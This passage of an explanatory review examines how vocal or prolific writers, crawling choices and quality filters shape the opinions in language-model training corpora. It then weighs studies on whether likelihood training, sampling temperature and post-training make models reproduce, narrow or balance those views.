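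On many subjects, active writers on Twitter differed little from other users. Wojcik and Hughes found that 61% of the most active tenth were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 60% of everyone else. In both groups, 64% said that black people are treated less fairly than white people.

On immigration, the gap was slightly wider. Among the most active tenth of users, 70% said that immigrants strengthen American society, compared with 65% of other users. Twitter users differed more from the public, at 66% against 57%. If opinion within each of the two groups of users did not vary with activity, weighting users by their number of tweets would raise the 66% only to about 69%. On that assumption, the 9-point difference between users and the public is about three times the 3-point effect of some users tweeting more than others.

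Those figures weight people by all their tweets, on any topic. The views in a corpus on a contested question depend on who writes about that question. Pew Research Center compared people with strong views of Donald Trump, then in his first term as president, across four populations. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the first two rows.

| View of Trump | US adults | Twitter users | All tweets | Tweets about national politics |
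|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disapprove | 48% | 55% | 80% | 72% |
| Strongly approve | 29% | 15% | 11% | 25% |
| Everyone else | 23% | 30% | 9% | 3% |

Strong disapprovers outnumbered strong approvers by 1.7 to 1 among the public and by 3.7 to 1 among Twitter users. In political tweets, the ratio fell to 2.9 to 1 because strong approvers on Twitter wrote more about politics per person, which partly offset their small numbers. People without a strong view made up nearly a quarter of the public but wrote only 3% of the political tweets.

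These are the views of the people who tweeted, and the researchers did not classify what each tweet said about Trump. Someone who strongly disapproved of him might have tweeted only to remind people to vote. Even so, people with mild or mixed opinions were almost absent, and counting their tweets can't show what they would have written.

Who writes also depends on the topic. Users aged 50 and over wrote 29% of all tweets in this study but 73% of those about national politics. Pew Research Center's *Politics on Twitter* (2022), which used later data and a different definition of political content, put their share of political tweets at 78%. A corpus could therefore record mostly older people's views on elections even if younger people wrote most of its text on other topics, such as music.

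Researchers agree less about whether active writers are more hostile or extreme. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, integrate research from several fields and argue that the norms people see on social media are often more extreme than those offline. Vuorio and Horne's findings seem to point the other way. They examined about 151,000 Reddit comments that mentioned Islam, Muslims or Arabs in January 2015, the month of the terrorist attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The most active quarter of users wrote 91% of these comments, and during most of the month their language was less negative than that of the least active quarter. But the researchers measured negativity with a list of positive and negative words, which captures tone and very little about opinions. A comment that condemned the murders, or one that condemned attacks on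 Muslims, would count as negative.

An experiment helps explain why some people write and others don't. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, placed 520 Americans in six private Reddit communities and invited them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Of these, 331 commented at least once. Excluding people who joined and then ignored the study, those who stayed silent were more likely to see the discussions as toxic and the group as polarised. Among those who commented, people tended to write more if they had these same impressions or felt further from the group's position. Cause and effect are uncertain because the researchers measured these impressions during the discussions, and arguing a lot may lead people to see more hostility.

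Some participants could earn $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment, and participation in their communities was more equal. Reminders to stay civil had no such effect. The amount people write therefore depends partly on the setting, so two websites whose users hold the same opinions could still contribute them to a corpus in different proportions.

### Prolific, loud, copied and coordinated

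The phrase "a vocal minority" covers writers who post often, writers whose posts are extreme or emphatic but perhaps few, and writers whose work is widely copied by others. It also covers a single organiser running a coordinated campaign of posts that appear to come from many independent people. Removing duplicates from a corpus helps with only some of these cases.

| Source of extra weight | How it adds weight | What removing duplicates does |
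|---|---|---|
| Prolific writer | Many different posts | Almost nothing, because the posts differ |
| Loud writer | None directly, though emphatic posts may attract more copying | Removes copies but leaves the original |
| Widely copied writer | Many copies of the same text | Removes whole copies, but can leave quotations and paraphrases |
| Coordinated campaign | Many posts for one organiser | Removes repeated text but leaves reworded text |

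In the example of the 1,000 residents, removing duplicates would change nothing if the 20 B-holders wrote each of their 50 posts afresh. If each of them had instead pasted one paragraph 50 times, removing duplicates would cut B from 1,000 posts to 20 and its share of posts from 89% to 14%, below its share of the residents.

Removing duplicates can also erase real agreement, for example by reducing a petition posted on a thousand websites to a single copy. When the reference population is people, the petition should count a thousand times if a thousand people posted it, but only once if one person did. A program that compares texts can't tell these two cases apart.

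Comparing whole documents misses some kinds of copying, such as quotation. *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter* points out that mainstream news media use small, vocal groups to represent public opinion. If ten newspapers quote the same post in ten different articles, the post keeps its extra weight even after a developer removes every duplicate article.

People who post toxic comments are often also prolific, although the evidence can overstate this overlap. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) drew on earlier data about 18 months of Reddit comments. In those data, 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one comment that an automated classifier rated severely toxic, and these accounts produced 33% of all content on the site, toxic or not. Part of the overlap arises because accounts that post more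 have more chances to post a toxic comment. If every comment by anyone had a one in a thousand chance of being toxic, an account with 10 comments would have a 1% chance of at least one toxic comment, and an account with 1,000 comments would have a 63% chance. The 3.1% figure also depends on a strict threshold for toxicity, and it rose to 33% of active accounts with the most lenient threshold that Lee and colleagues tried.

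The same study found that people tend to confuse the volume of posts with the number of people behind them. In its first survey, Americans guessed that accounts that had posted a severely toxic comment produced 38% of Reddit's content, close to the real 33%. But they also guessed that 38% of accounts had posted such a comment, about twelve times the real figure. Readers of a mirroring model's answers could make the same mistake.

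### What crawlers and filters add

People can influence a corpus without writing any of it. OpenAI built GPT-2's corpus from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from 2016 that put Reddit's users at 71% male, 43% liberal and 19% conservative. Reddit users selected the pages, journalists at outlets such as the BBC and the *Guardian* wrote much of the text, and neither group was a representative sample of the public.

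Filters then select text by style. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI used a quality filter, a program trained to distinguish random web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas tended to get higher scores, which made them more likely to pass.

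Each of these effects was modest. A school's average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the urban share of the population was 14 percentage points higher. Together, all the school and area characteristics explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Newspapers in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher, but that correlation doesn't control for wealth, education or city life, which overlap with political leaning.

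Subject and style made a larger difference. Among opinion articles, one entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" subtracted 5. This puts a resident who writes "I want my street back" at a disadvantage to a columnist who discusses the same street at length in the third person. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores, so the filter wasn't measuring accuracy.

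Other filters remove pages that contain particular words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from an April 2019 crawl of the web. Its makers removed every document that contained a word on a list of obscene or offensive terms. This cut the number of documents by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, and the number of tokens by about 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The filter removed a larger share of tokens because long documents have more chances to contain a listed word.

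The word list also affected dialects unequally. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to sort documents by the dialect of English they most resembled. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only about 31% of all removed documents belonged to largely sexual groups, while others concerned medicine, law or politics.

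The filter would change the balance of opinion on car-free streets only if speakers of these dialects held different views about them from other writers. It affects text about same-sex marriage more directly, because documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues found legislative discussions of same-sex marriage among the documents it removed.

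Filters can also leave in material that people expect them to remove. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) tested a method that ranks web pages by how closely their language resembles a target such as Wikipedia, using 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl, the public archive from which C4 also comes. Pages with at least three sexual terms from a list made up 1.36% of the whole sample but only 0.42% of the best-ranked third. The share of hate speech hardly changed, with one detector flagging 5.2% of all pages and 5.8% of the best-ranked third. This kind of method favours polished prose over clumsy prose, even when the polished prose expresses more hostile views.

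Finally, developers decide how much of their training text comes from each source. Dodge and colleagues report that GPT-3's mixture was about 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% pages linked from Reddit, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. These shares need not match the sizes of the sources. If a source makes up 1% of the collected tokens but 3% of the training text, its writers' views get three times the weight they would have if the developer sampled each source in proportion to its size.

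GPT-3's filter and C4 are old, and their percentages don't describe the corpora used to train current systems. They still show how a rule about words or style can change whose writing remains, even when nobody has chosen between opinions.

### From social media to web corpora

The figures for Twitter and Reddit do not apply directly to a web corpus. In C4, the website with the most tokens was Google's collection of patents, and Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific journals were also among the largest sources. Someone who tweets 138 times a month may not appear in such a corpus at all, while a patent lawyer may be heavily represented. Patents rarely discuss contested questions, so concentration within a contested topic matters more than concentration across the whole corpus. For abortion, for example, a developer would need to know how many people wrote the documents about it and how much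 each of them wrote.

It is difficult to find out whose views a body of online text records, because crawled pages often don't identify their authors. The nearest available measure is how concentrated the text is by website. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the about 311,000 web domains in an open copy of the GPT-2 corpus supplied 75% of the documents. This resembles the inequality on Twitter, but it is measured across domains rather than authors. A newspaper's domain can hold the work of hundreds of journalists, and a blogging platform's the work of many thousands of people, so the figure may overstate how concentrated authorship is. It may also understate it, because one organisation can run many websites.

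Authors' locations are just as hard to determine. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51% of the pages in C4 were hosted in the United States, and that India, with tens of millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. But an Indian author's website may well be hosted in the United States.

Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking authors' demographics on a large scale would involve invasive surveillance, and Dodge and colleagues consider inferring an author's identity from a document both infeasible and ethically questionable. Even complete information about authors would leave out people who don't write. In the example, it would let a developer correct for the 20 B-holders who wrote 50 posts each, but the developer would still need a survey to learn what the other 968 residents think.

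## Does likelihood training reproduce the views in its texts?

In theory, likelihood training produces a model that mirrors its corpus, because the training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the texts. In practice, the match is approximate and depends on how the user words the question, and the settings developers use to generate text can undo it.

### Why matching the texts gives the lowest loss

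Researchers call the number that training minimises the loss. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. A model that gave the actual token a probability of one half loses 1 bit, and a model that gave it one quarter loses 2. The average loss over everything that follows a given passage splits into two parts:

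expected loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

Here P is how often each continuation follows the passage in the texts, and Q is the probability that the model gives to each.

H(P) is the entropy, −Σ P log P, which measures how unpredictable the texts are. If 70% of texts favour car-free streets and 30% oppose them, nobody can be sure which view the next text will take, so even a perfect model has this part of the loss. KL(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true frequencies. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Training can't change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence, which brings the model's probabilities closer to the frequencies.

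The table shows the loss for texts that split 70/30 between view A and view B, when a single token settles the view.

| Model's probabilities for A and B | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.881 | 0.068 | 0.949 |
| 85% and 15% | 0.881 | 0.104 | 0.985 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.881 | 1.122 | 2.003 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.881 | infinite | infinite |

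Likelihood training therefore strongly penalizes a model for stating only the majority view. As Wu and Bodhwani note, the divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that occurs. The loss is also asymmetric. If the true share for answer A is 70%, a model that gives it 85% has a higher loss than one that gives it 55%, although both are off by 15 points.

Real training stops well short of the lowest possible loss, so this argument alone shows little about real models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a version that assumes less. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on many questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability across those questions would reduce the loss. If the correction is easy to learn, a well-trained base model should already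 have learned it.

They tested this on questions with known answers. For each question they sampled many replies, grouped them by meaning and compared the most common answer's share of the replies with how often that answer was correct. Base models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were reliably well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence. This supports the theory, but less directly than a test on opinions would. Calibration is measured across many questions, so a model can be calibrated overall while giving a view too much probability on one question and too little on another.

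### Texts, not views or people

The loss compares strings of tokens. A view's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it, so a model that matched the probability of every text would match the views too. Training does not push an imperfect model to get the views right first, because the loss penalizes an error about wording like any other error. *Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is penalized for predicting "mom" where the text has "mother", although the meaning is the same.

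Wording also accounts for nearly all of the loss. Suppose an article about car-free streets has 300 tokens and the model's loss is 3 bits per token, or 900 bits in total. Giving view A a probability of 85% instead of 70% adds about 0.1 bits on average, roughly one part in 9,000. This extra loss adds up over many articles, but a model with limited capacity can usually reduce its loss more by improving its grammar or its knowledge of street names.

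A perfect match to the texts also does not correct for writers' unequal weights. In the example of the 1,000 residents, a model that had learned the filtered posts perfectly would express view B in 81% of its new posts, although only 40% of residents held that view.

### The prompt selects a kind of writer

P and Q both describe what comes after a particular passage, so a model that mirrors its corpus will express each view at different rates after different prompts. Suppose that, of 1,000 texts, 700 favour car-free streets and 300 oppose them. The phrase "war on motorists" appears in 14 of the texts in favour (one in fifty) and 30 of those against (one in ten), so opponents wrote 68% of the texts that contain it. A model that has learned the corpus well will therefore mostly produce text against car-free streets after a prompt with that phrase, although most texts in the corpus favour them.

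A prompt's phrasing is evidence about who is writing, and a good predictor uses it, so it isn't a failure of training when the views in a model's output change with the phrasing. But it means that no single set of proportions is "the model's view". The model draws on different writers when a prompt resembles a council report than when it resembles a forum post, and when given a neutral-sounding survey question, it draws on whatever texts most resemble survey questions.

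Most prompts never appear in the corpus, so the model has no continuation frequencies to match. It has to generalise from passages that resemble the prompt, and its output depends on which resemblances it has learned. Its probabilities match the frequencies in the text exactly only if the text is unlimited and the model is large enough to represent every frequency.

### Contradictory claims at known frequencies

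A direct test needs a corpus in which the researcher controls how often each claim appears. For the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule, so the model saw two consistent and equally common ways of answering.

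Models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 44% to 49% of the two solutions' combined probability. According to Krestnikov, the share fell below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings tend to get more probability. In a later experiment, models with up to 3.08 billion parameters assigned the correct solution 49% to 51%, closely matching the frequencies without favoring the correct solution.

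The models usually ranked the more common side higher. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the models ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs. Because these figures count rankings rather than probabilities, a model that gave the false solution a probability of exactly 60% on every problem would have ranked it first every time. The 72% therefore suggests that the models' probabilities varied a good deal from problem to problem.

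Predictable answers also seem to get more probability than their share of the corpus, at the expense of unpredictable ones. When the wrong solutions contained random errors instead of following a rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions 59% of the probability, although they were still only half of the corpus. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct ones got 36% instead of the 20% that frequency alone would give. The advantage disappeared when the model could learn to predict the error from a digit in the problem.

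If opinions work the same way, a view could get more than its share when people defend it with a consistent set of arguments, and less when they hold it for many unrelated reasons. Nobody can infer this from arithmetic alone, and Krestnikov makes no claims about large commercial models.

The experiments also show that limited capacity can keep a model from matching its corpus. In a comparison between the correct solution and about 17 possible errors, the smallest model gave the errors about a third of the probability, even when the corpus contained no wrong solutions. The 86-million-parameter model gave them 0.3%.

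### Lower temperature and the repeated slogan

Even a model that has learned the right proportions may not produce them when it writes. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power of 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, this squares the probabilities, so a 70/30 split becomes about 84/16. As the temperature approaches zero, the split approaches 100/0 and the minority view disappears.

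This calculation is exact only when a single token determines the view, as when the model answers "yes" or "no". With longer answers, a lower temperature can turn a minority view into the usual answer, because the most probable text may be a slogan that a minority repeats. In the last column of the table, 60% of texts support A, split evenly among ten sentences (6% each), and 40% support B with one slogan. Each of the eleven sentences starts with a different token, so the first token determines the rest.

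| Temperature | One token settles the view (A/B) | Ten sentences against one slogan (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70/30 | 60/40 |
| 0.8 | 74/26 | 48/52 |
| 0.5 | 84/16 | 18/82 |
| Near 0 | 100/0 | 0/100 |

The result depends on where the sentences diverge. If all ten sentences for A began with "Yes" and the slogan began with "No", the model would first choose between "Yes" at 60% and "No" at 40%, and at a temperature near zero it would always pick A. Two corpora with identical shares of opinion can therefore produce opposite answers if people phrase those opinions differently.

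Krestnikov's models showed a similar effect. The 12-million-parameter model assigned correct solutions 32% of the probability after training on random errors and 46% after training on one consistent false rule. But when it always picked the most probable next token, it solved 47% of test problems after training on random errors and only 32% after training on the false rule. This is probably because the random errors split their probability among many different strings, so the correct solution was more probable than any one of them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the probabilities and the test scores come from different problems.

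Sampling at a temperature of 1 keeps the model's proportions unchanged, so it is the appropriate setting for measuring what a model has learned from its corpus. The two main studies that compare models' political answers with their training texts both use this setting.

### The political lean of corpora and models

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three model families with public training texts: OLMo 3 (from the Allen Institute for AI), Falcon2 and Pythia. They chose families whose texts overlap little or not at all. They took a large random sample from each corpus, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text, and used two language models to label each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

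They also measured how closely each model's leanings on eight policy issues followed those of its corpus. The last column gives the correlation, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Corpus and its use | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3 base model, main stage) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
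| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3 base model, final stage) | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2 base model) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (Pythia base model) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example replies (OLMo 3 post-training) | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preferred and rejected replies (OLMo 3 post-training) | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

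Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, making up between 62% and 86% of the partisan documents. More than nine in ten documents were neutral, so the lean applies to only a small part of each corpus.

The classifier's labels contain errors. On 2,923 American news articles that people had rated, it missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones. It was wrong about 17% of the articles it labelled left-leaning and 20% of those it labelled right-leaning. It did better on 145 documents of the kind found in Dolma, missing 19% of the left-leaning ones and 11% of the right-leaning ones. Because the classifier missed a larger share of left-leaning texts, Ceron and colleagues suggest that their figures may understate the left's share.

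There is also a risk in the other direction, because nearly all documents are neutral and even a low error rate among them would produce many false partisan labels. If the classifier mislabelled 1% of Dolma's neutral documents, about one in six of the documents it labelled partisan would actually be neutral, and the ratio would depend on which side those documents were assigned to.

As a second check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 well-known news outlets in the three corpora that record web addresses. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the matched documents. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so the share would be similar if every outlet supplied the same number of documents, and the check therefore adds less evidence than it appears to.

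The test of the models' own leanings used 239 statements from voting advice applications, websites that help voters in seven European countries find a party that agrees with them. One statement is a proposal for free childcare for at least three days a week. Each statement appeared in six wordings, each combined with 12 sets of instructions. Sampling 30 answers to each of these 72 versions gave 2,160 answers per statement. A model's score on an issue runs from −1 (it always opposes the policy) to 1 (it always supports it).

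GPT-5.4 mini classified each document in the corpora by whether it supported or opposed the same eight policies, such as environmental protection and restrictions on migration. On 200 documents that people had labelled, an average of 78% of the positions it reported were correct (precision), and it found an average of 84% of the positions present (recall). The corpus score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total.

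The average correlation between models and corpora was 0.88. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. Each correlation is calculated from only eight data points, one per issue, so even the significant ones are imprecise. For example, Falcon2's correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98.

### Supreme Court cases

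Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, asked whether models resemble their training texts more than the public. They used a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For each case, between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had said whether they agreed with the ruling. The researchers gave eight models the same choices and sampled 30 answers per case.

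The researchers searched the corpora for documents containing keywords from each case. In Dolma, an earlier version of the OLMo 3 corpus, they found 206 documents for *Baze v. Rees*, a case on execution by lethal injection. Meta's Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each document supported the ruling, from 1 to 5. The researchers also rated 80 documents by hand, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the model's.

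Two versions of OLMo trained on Dolma correlated with it at 0.57 and 0.63. Most of the eight models showed no significant correlation with the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans. In further tests, the two OLMo versions and GPT-4o correlated significantly more strongly with several corpora than with the surveyed groups. We would expect these results if models learn the views in texts and those views differ from the public's.

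There were exceptions. Llama 3 70B correlated with the RedPajama corpus at 0.53 and with Democrats at 0.48, a difference that could easily be chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public as a whole, but this correlation was not significantly stronger than its correlation with any corpus. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with any corpus, perhaps because it had learned from text in many languages while the researchers examined English. Only the OLMo models had trained on exactly the corpus they were compared with. For the other models, the researchers either used public corpora that approximated the real training texts or, as with GPT-4o, knew nothing about those texts.

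The OLMo correlations are also moderate. Squaring them shows that differences between the texts account for 32% and 40% of the variation in the models' answers across cases. The corpus figure is an average rating, so it can be the same for a corpus of neutral documents and one divided evenly between strong support and strong opposition.

### What the correlations can and can't show

A high correlation shows that a model and its corpus order the issues in much the same way, but the proportions can still differ. In RefinedWeb, 79% of the documents that took a side on environmental protection supported more of it, and 43% of those on law and order supported tougher policies. A model that leaned half as strongly as RefinedWeb on all eight issues would support those two policies in 65% and 47% of its answers, and its correlation with the corpus would be 1. The correlation would also be 1 for a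 model that was 20 points less favourable to every policy, although that model would support environmental protection only 59% of the time.

*Beyond Averages* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce a consumer survey about brands and promotions. Several models' brand choices correlated above 0.85 with people's across conditions. But when asked how likely they were to buy, most models gave the same answer every time or reversed the human pattern, and their answers about quantity varied too little.

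Neither political study shows that the corpus caused the model's lean. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations "associative rather than causal". One reason for caution is that their four corpora for base models are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so Falcon2's answers would correlate with the Pile almost as strongly as with RefinedWeb. Xu and colleagues found that six of their eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, although only two had trained on it. The results are consistent with models learning the general lean of English text on the web, but they can't show which texts are responsible.

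Both studies also used a language model to judge the documents. If the judge tends to read ambiguous documents a certain way and the tested models' answers lean the same way, some of the agreement between documents and answers could come from that shared tendency. In the Supreme Court study, Llama 3 70B was both the judge and one of the tested models. Checks against human labels reduce this concern but don't eliminate it.

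To establish a cause, researchers would have to change the views in a corpus, retrain the model and compare the results, as Krestnikov did with arithmetic. Until they do this for opinions at a realistic scale, the best reading is that models lean the same way as their texts on most issues, but how closely they match the proportions of views in those texts is unknown.

### Answers that vary less than people's

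Comparisons with surveys do measure proportions, although they compare models with people instead of texts. Santurkar and colleagues helped establish this method in 2023 by comparing models' answers with those of Americans in Pew surveys. Studies of newer models mostly find that the models' answers vary less than people's.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared simulated answers with human ones in several large datasets. In one dataset, the model's answers varied less than people's on 92.4% of the outcomes. Their typical standard deviation was about half the human figure, and on 28 outcomes the model gave the same answer every time. Across four datasets, the model effectively used fewer of the available options than people did on 75% to 99% of questions.

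Narrowing can go unnoticed when researchers pool data from different periods. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model simulated finance chiefs' ratings of their own optimism from 0 to 100. Over the whole period, the simulated ratings had a standard deviation of 16.2, close to the 17.6 of real executives. Within a single quarter, the standard deviation was 12.3 for the simulated ratings and 16.5 for the real ones. The model's ratings followed changes in the economy but understated how much executives disagreed at any one time by about 25%.

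How closely a model matches the spread of human opinion depends heavily on how researchers ask. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, put 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans to GPT-4o mini. They first had the model answer each question 20 times as a member of a group, such as white conservative women. The standard deviation of its answers was on average 0.423 below the human figure. When they instead asked the model for the group's percentages, the standard deviation implied by those percentages was on average 0.042 above the human figure. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found the same contrast with other models, which came several times closer to the human distribution when they stated it than when they gave single answers.

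As in the earlier tests by Meister and colleagues, the models described the disagreement fairly well but didn't reproduce it when they answered. However, GPT-4o mini's training data may include some of the survey's results, since the data run to October 2023, after the results came out.

Models don't always narrow the range of answers. *SocioBench* (2025) found that, on ten questions about family and health, three of four models exaggerated the most popular answers, Llama 3.3 70B most of all, while the fourth, Qwen3-32B, tended to spread its answers too evenly. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security Surveys* (2026), models gave too much probability to options that few experts chose.

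Some of the concentration in models' survey answers may come from the order and labels of the options rather than from opinions. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the answers depend strongly on both, and that adjusting for this moves the answers towards an even split. For example, if a model favours whichever option comes first, its answers will look like a firm opinion as long as the order stays the same.

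### How post-training changes the proportions

Most of the models in these surveys had been through post-training, which often has a different goal from likelihood training. When developers reward a model for replies that raters prefer, the reward itself doesn't penalise dropping a view found in the texts. If replies expressing A get even a slightly higher reward than those expressing B, the model maximises its average reward by always expressing A.

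Developers usually limit this by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best balance between reward and penalty then has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model splits 70/30 between A and B. If replies expressing A earn a reward higher by β, the split becomes 86/14, and a difference of 2β makes it 95/5. If replies expressing B earn the extra β instead, the split becomes 46/54, so the minority view becomes the majority. If raters prefer replies that present both sides, one-sided replies of both kinds become rarer, which fits the change Lake and colleagues observed between the base and chat versions of Llama 2.

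Tests by Nakkiran and colleagues support the idea that reward-based training disturbs the proportions a base model has learned. Base models were well calibrated when they answered briefly, but training them with rewards to follow instructions systematically broke that calibration. The tests used questions with correct answers and measured calibration, so they are only indirect evidence that this training narrows the spread of opinions.

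Some post-training still uses likelihood, but on a much smaller and more selective collection of texts. OLMo 3 learns to predict example replies token by token, as it learned to predict web pages. The loss is then lower for a model that matches the examples, whose left-to-right ratio is 6.28, than for one that matches the original corpus, whose ratio is 1.77. The examples also expressed a significantly stronger stance than the base models' corpora on five of the eight policy issues.

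Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes a model's politics. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between their models' leanings and the post-training data, and they cite earlier work suggesting the shift is small. Ceron and colleagues report correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 with post-training data, but those data lean in the same direction as the original corpus on every issue. The OLMo 3 base model also already had correlations above 0.9 with its own training texts. Post-training could therefore make a model's answers much more uniform while leaving the direction of its views almost unchanged, and a correlation across issues would barely reflect the added uniformity.

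## Can likelihood training make a model impartial?

Likelihood training makes a model impartial only if the texts it learns from are already impartial. Developers can make the model more impartial by choosing or reweighting the texts, or by training it further, but they have to decide what counts as balance because the loss does not define it.

### What the texts would have to be like

An equation makes the swap test exact. Let s(x) be a prompt x with the two sides exchanged, and s(y) a reply y with the same exchange. A model passes if, for every prompt and reply,

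Q(s(y) | s(x)) = Q(y | x)

Here y covers only how a reply treats the two sides, not the facts it reports. If a model matches its texts perfectly, its probabilities Q equal the frequencies P in the texts, so the equation holds for the model exactly when it holds for the texts.

The question "What should the city do about car-free streets?" names neither side, so exchanging the sides leaves it unchanged. The equation then requires answers A and B to be equally probable. If these are the only two answers, a model that matches its texts meets this requirement only when the texts split 50/50. If they split 70/30, the gap is 40 percentage points, and it is still at least 30 if imperfect training leaves the model's probabilities off by 5 points. None of the corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined came close to an even split between left-leaning and right-leaning documents.

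Nothing in the loss rewards a model for treating opposing sides equally. On texts that split 70/30 between two sides, a model that gives each side 50% has an expected loss of 1 bit, compared with 0.881 bits for a model that matches the texts. Likelihood training would therefore move an even-handed model towards the side that most of the texts take.

The condition for passing the swap test is different when a request names a side. Nearly all the texts that follow "Write the best case for expanding car-free streets" will favour expansion, whatever the overall split between the two sides. The model passes if those texts are as long, careful and persuasive as the ones that follow the opposite request. A model could therefore pass when users ask for one side's case and fail when they ask an open question.

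### Equal numbers, unequal arguments

An even split between positions is not enough to make a model impartial either. Suppose 50 texts are 1,000-token essays defending A and 50 are 10-token slogans for B. A model that matches them will write a full argument for A half the time and a slogan for B the other half. A user who gets an essay will learn far more about the issue than one who gets a slogan.

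If the developer balanced the tokens instead, the frequencies would be worse. The developer would have to count each slogan 100 times, and the model would then answer with a slogan in 99% of its replies.

Even if both sides wrote equally good essays, a model that matched them would give each user only one side, like the fair coin described earlier. A single reply can be impartial only if the texts the model imitates set out both cases. Likelihood training on such texts can work, and developers use it as part of teaching assistants to give balanced replies. The impartiality then comes from whoever wrote or selected the texts.

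### Weighting texts by position

A developer could try to correct a 70/30 split by weighting each text that supports B by 7/3 in the loss. Each side then has a total weight of 70, and the loss is lowest when the model gives each side 50%.

This requires a list of positions, and the list affects the result. In the city where 50% want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access, a developer who lists two positions, "expand" and "keep", gives expansion of some kind half the weight. A developer who lists all three gives it two thirds. The shares in the texts don't determine which list is right. Rare positions also need very large weights. If 1% of texts express a view, each must count 99 times as much as each other text for the view to equal the rest, and the model will learn that view from few writers.

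Reweighting also requires a label for each text, and people disagree about the labels. Two annotators labelled 200 documents for Ceron and colleagues. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on financial policy. Errors in labels can undo much of the correction. Suppose a classifier mislabels one text in five on each side of the 70/30 split. It will label 62% of the texts A and 38% B. If the developer gives these two groups equal weight, about 64% of the weight will still belong to texts that favour A.

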